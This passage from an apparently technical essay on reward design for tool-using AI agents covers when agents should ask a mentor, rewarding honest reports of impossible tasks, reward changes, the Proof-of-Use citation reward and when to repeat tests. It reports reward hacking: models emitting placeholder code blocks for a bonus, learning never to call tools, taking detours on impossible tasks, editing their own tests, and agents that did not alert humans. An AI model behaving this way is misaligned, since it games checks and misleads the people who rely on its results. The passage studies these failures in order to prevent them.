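$$1 + 2\left(\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\cdots+\frac{1}{T}\right).$$

That comes to fewer than 10 questions for 100 files and about 19 for 10,000, and the agent never deletes a file it should have kept.

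The guarantee requires that the mentor is always right, that age is the only thing that matters, and that files arrive in random order. Without random order, every new file could fall in the remaining gap, and the agent would have to ask every time. A new action can also undermine the old answers. The mentor may have allowed deletions because backups existed, so an agent that gains the ability to delete backups would need to start asking again.

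An agent also needs a reason to ask. If asking reduces its reward by $c$, and acting without asking brings a loss $L$ with probability $p$, asking is the better choice when $pL > c$. Under a grader that checks only whether the task is finished, $L$ is zero, so asking is a bad choice whenever $c$ is positive. Hardly any of the agents in the Hugging Face incident considered alerting a human.

### Reporting that a task can't be done

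The same agents spent much of their discussion on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. An agent given an impossible task needs an honest way to end it, and the reward function should reward the agent for doing so.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) comes close to rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In its training for multi-step tool use, some examples call for no tool, and the agent earns 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. Because the rule counts only the calls, an agent that made none and invented an answer would also earn 1. Rewarding an agent for reporting an impossible task therefore requires checking the report itself.

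Such a reward could remove much of the incentive for detours. In the earlier example of eight attempts at an impossible task, training reinforced the detour because the other seven attempts scored 0. If those seven had earned 1 for an accurate report, the average score would have been 1, and training would not have favoured the detour. If the seven reports had earned 1 and the grader had given the detour 0, because nobody could have solved the task properly, the detour would have scored 0.875 below the average.

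An agent rewarded for reporting that a task is impossible may give up on tasks that are merely hard. A designer can't treat repeated failure as proof that a task is impossible. To include some difficult tasks in training, He et al. kept 1,000 that their model had failed in all four attempts. It is safer to break some tasks on purpose, for example by removing a file they need, and reward reports only on those.

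### Changing what the reward pays for

Some uncovered actions are low-effort imitations of good ones, and removing them would remove the good ones too, so the designer has to change the reward instead. This is easier than renegotiating a contract because the agent doesn't have to agree, but the new reward can introduce a new mistake.

In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wanted a model to write code when answering questions about images, for instance to crop or measure a picture. Without a reward for using tools, the model wrote faulty code at first and then stopped writing code. When they added a bonus for producing code, the model began to write working programs, but with further training it settled on exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments. It received the bonus for any block of code, and a block without working code was the easiest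 to produce.

Rewarding an agent for avoiding tools can fail just as badly. In *S1-VL* (2026), a model got the full tool-use reward when it made no calls, and learned never to make any. The revised reward gave nothing for no calls, the full amount for one, and less for each call beyond that, plus a bonus for using at least one tool. The model started using tools again. But a bonus for the first call also led to the empty code in DeepEyesV2, so a designer who copies this repair should check what the calls contain.

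Other rewards cause too many tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a model to use chemistry tools and, in one experiment, rewarded it for making every necessary call without penalizing unnecessary ones. The model made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed on average, and in 97 percent of runs it used up its allowance without answering. Penalizing unnecessary calls solved the problem.

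*OpenReward* (2025) compared three ways to reward a model that uses tools to judge long answers. The model searched too little when it got no reward for choosing the right tool, and too much when it got that reward even if its final judgement was wrong. The version that worked rewarded the right tool only when the final judgement was also right.

More tool use isn't always better. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that under ordinary training, a model's tool use fell towards zero while its accuracy improved. A bonus quickly increased the number of calls but raised accuracy only modestly. A designer should check that an action helps before rewarding it.

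### Paying for evidence the agent used

*Proof-of-Use* tries to reward agents for using a tool's results instead of just calling the tool. Its agents answer questions by searching several sources. The agents it compares them with earned reward for correct format and correct answers, and could meet both requirements without relying on what they had retrieved.

Under the new scheme, every retrieved passage has an identifier. After each search the agent must declare whether the results were helpful and cite the passages it relied on. The total reward is the average of three parts, or −1 if the format is invalid:

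$$R = \frac{R_{\text{cite}} + R_{\text{pt}} + R_a}{3}.$$

The first part, $R_{\text{cite}}$, is the average of a per-step score, which is +1 if the declaration and citations are consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could score well on this by citing passages at random, so the second part tests whether their content affects the agent's judgment. The training software replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and rewards the agent by how much its probability of calling them helpful falls, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. When the agent has called the results unhelpful, the software instead inserts a relevant-looking passage, and the probability should rise.

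The third part, $R_a$, scores the answer. Early in training it depends mostly on whether the cited passages support the answer. As the agent gets more questions right, the weight moves to whether the answer is correct.

The main comparison is with DeepResearcher+, an agent that had the same search tools and the older kind of reward. The figures are scores from a language-model judge. Training used questions from only the first two collections.

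| Question collection | DeepResearcher+ | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 61.7 | 67.2 |
| 2Wiki | 67.4 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 58.7 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 82.1 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 26.5 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 54.5 | 61.2 |

The new reward also made the agent less sensitive to a useless tool. On one set of biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered the score of an agent with the older reward from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use agent's score fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. When the researchers replaced search results with the single word "content", the agent with the older reward often reasoned as if it had found something, while the Proof-of-Use agent described the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

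The reward is probably not the only reason for the Proof-of-Use agent's results. The agent first learned from worked examples written by GPT-5, which may have given it an advantage over DeepResearcher+. Those examples weren't enough by themselves, since a model trained only on them scored 45.5 on HotpotQA and 41.9 on 2Wiki. The substitution test also measures the agent's declaration, not its answer, so an agent could learn to judge passages accurately and still answer from memory, though the third part of the reward makes this harder. The method covers only search tools, so a designer would need a different test of use for tools that send messages or change files.

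### When to repeat old tests

Each of these responses changes which actions the agent can take or how they are rewarded, so earlier test results may no longer apply. How much testing the designer has to repeat depends on what changed.

The full comparison with and without a new tool is needed even if the tool is harmless and the reward stays the same. Giving DeepResearcher more sources raised its score on 2Wiki from 66.6 to 67.4 but lowered its score on Natural Questions from 61.9 to 58.7. With the added sources, the agent also used web search for 94.6 percent of its calls and almost stopped opening the pages it found.

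After removing an action, the designer should repeat the tests in which the agent used it and look for substitutes. A new reward can change the ranking of every action, including those that never caused trouble, so the designer must repeat all the old comparisons. Further training also requires repeating them, because the agent may have learned to take a shortcut it used to ignore. If the agent is a quantilizer or is penalized for distance from a base policy, changing the base policy requires repeating them too.

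The designer also has to repeat tests after deciding that an action was acceptable all along. Anthropic corrected the airline part of τ2-bench to deal with the loopholes and several other faults in its tasks and grading. On the original version, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly tied, at 70.1 and 70 percent. On the corrected version they scored 87.8 and 77.4 percent, so anyone choosing between them by the original scores would have missed a gap of more than 10 points.

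### Matching the response to the action

The choice among these responses depends mainly on whether people can undo the action's effects, whether a check reliably catches its misuse, and whether the action is useful enough to keep. If the effects can't be undone, a check helps only if it works before the action takes effect. The coding agent's edits to its tests are reversible and easy to detect, but it doesn't need write access to the old tests to do its job, so the designer can remove that access and let it add new tests in a separate file.

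| Can people undo it? | Does a check catch misuse? | Is it valuable? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Keep it, and correct the reward so that good uses pay |
| Yes | Yes | No | Remove it if that costs little, or make it earn nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keep the agent near reviewed uses, and reward evidence of real use |
| Yes | No | No | Remove the access it depends on, then look for substitutes |
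| No | Yes, beforehand | Yes | Block flagged uses until a person approves them, and penalise side effects |
| No | No | Yes | Try it only on a disposable copy, and ask before every real use |
| No | Either | No | Remove it before any further training |
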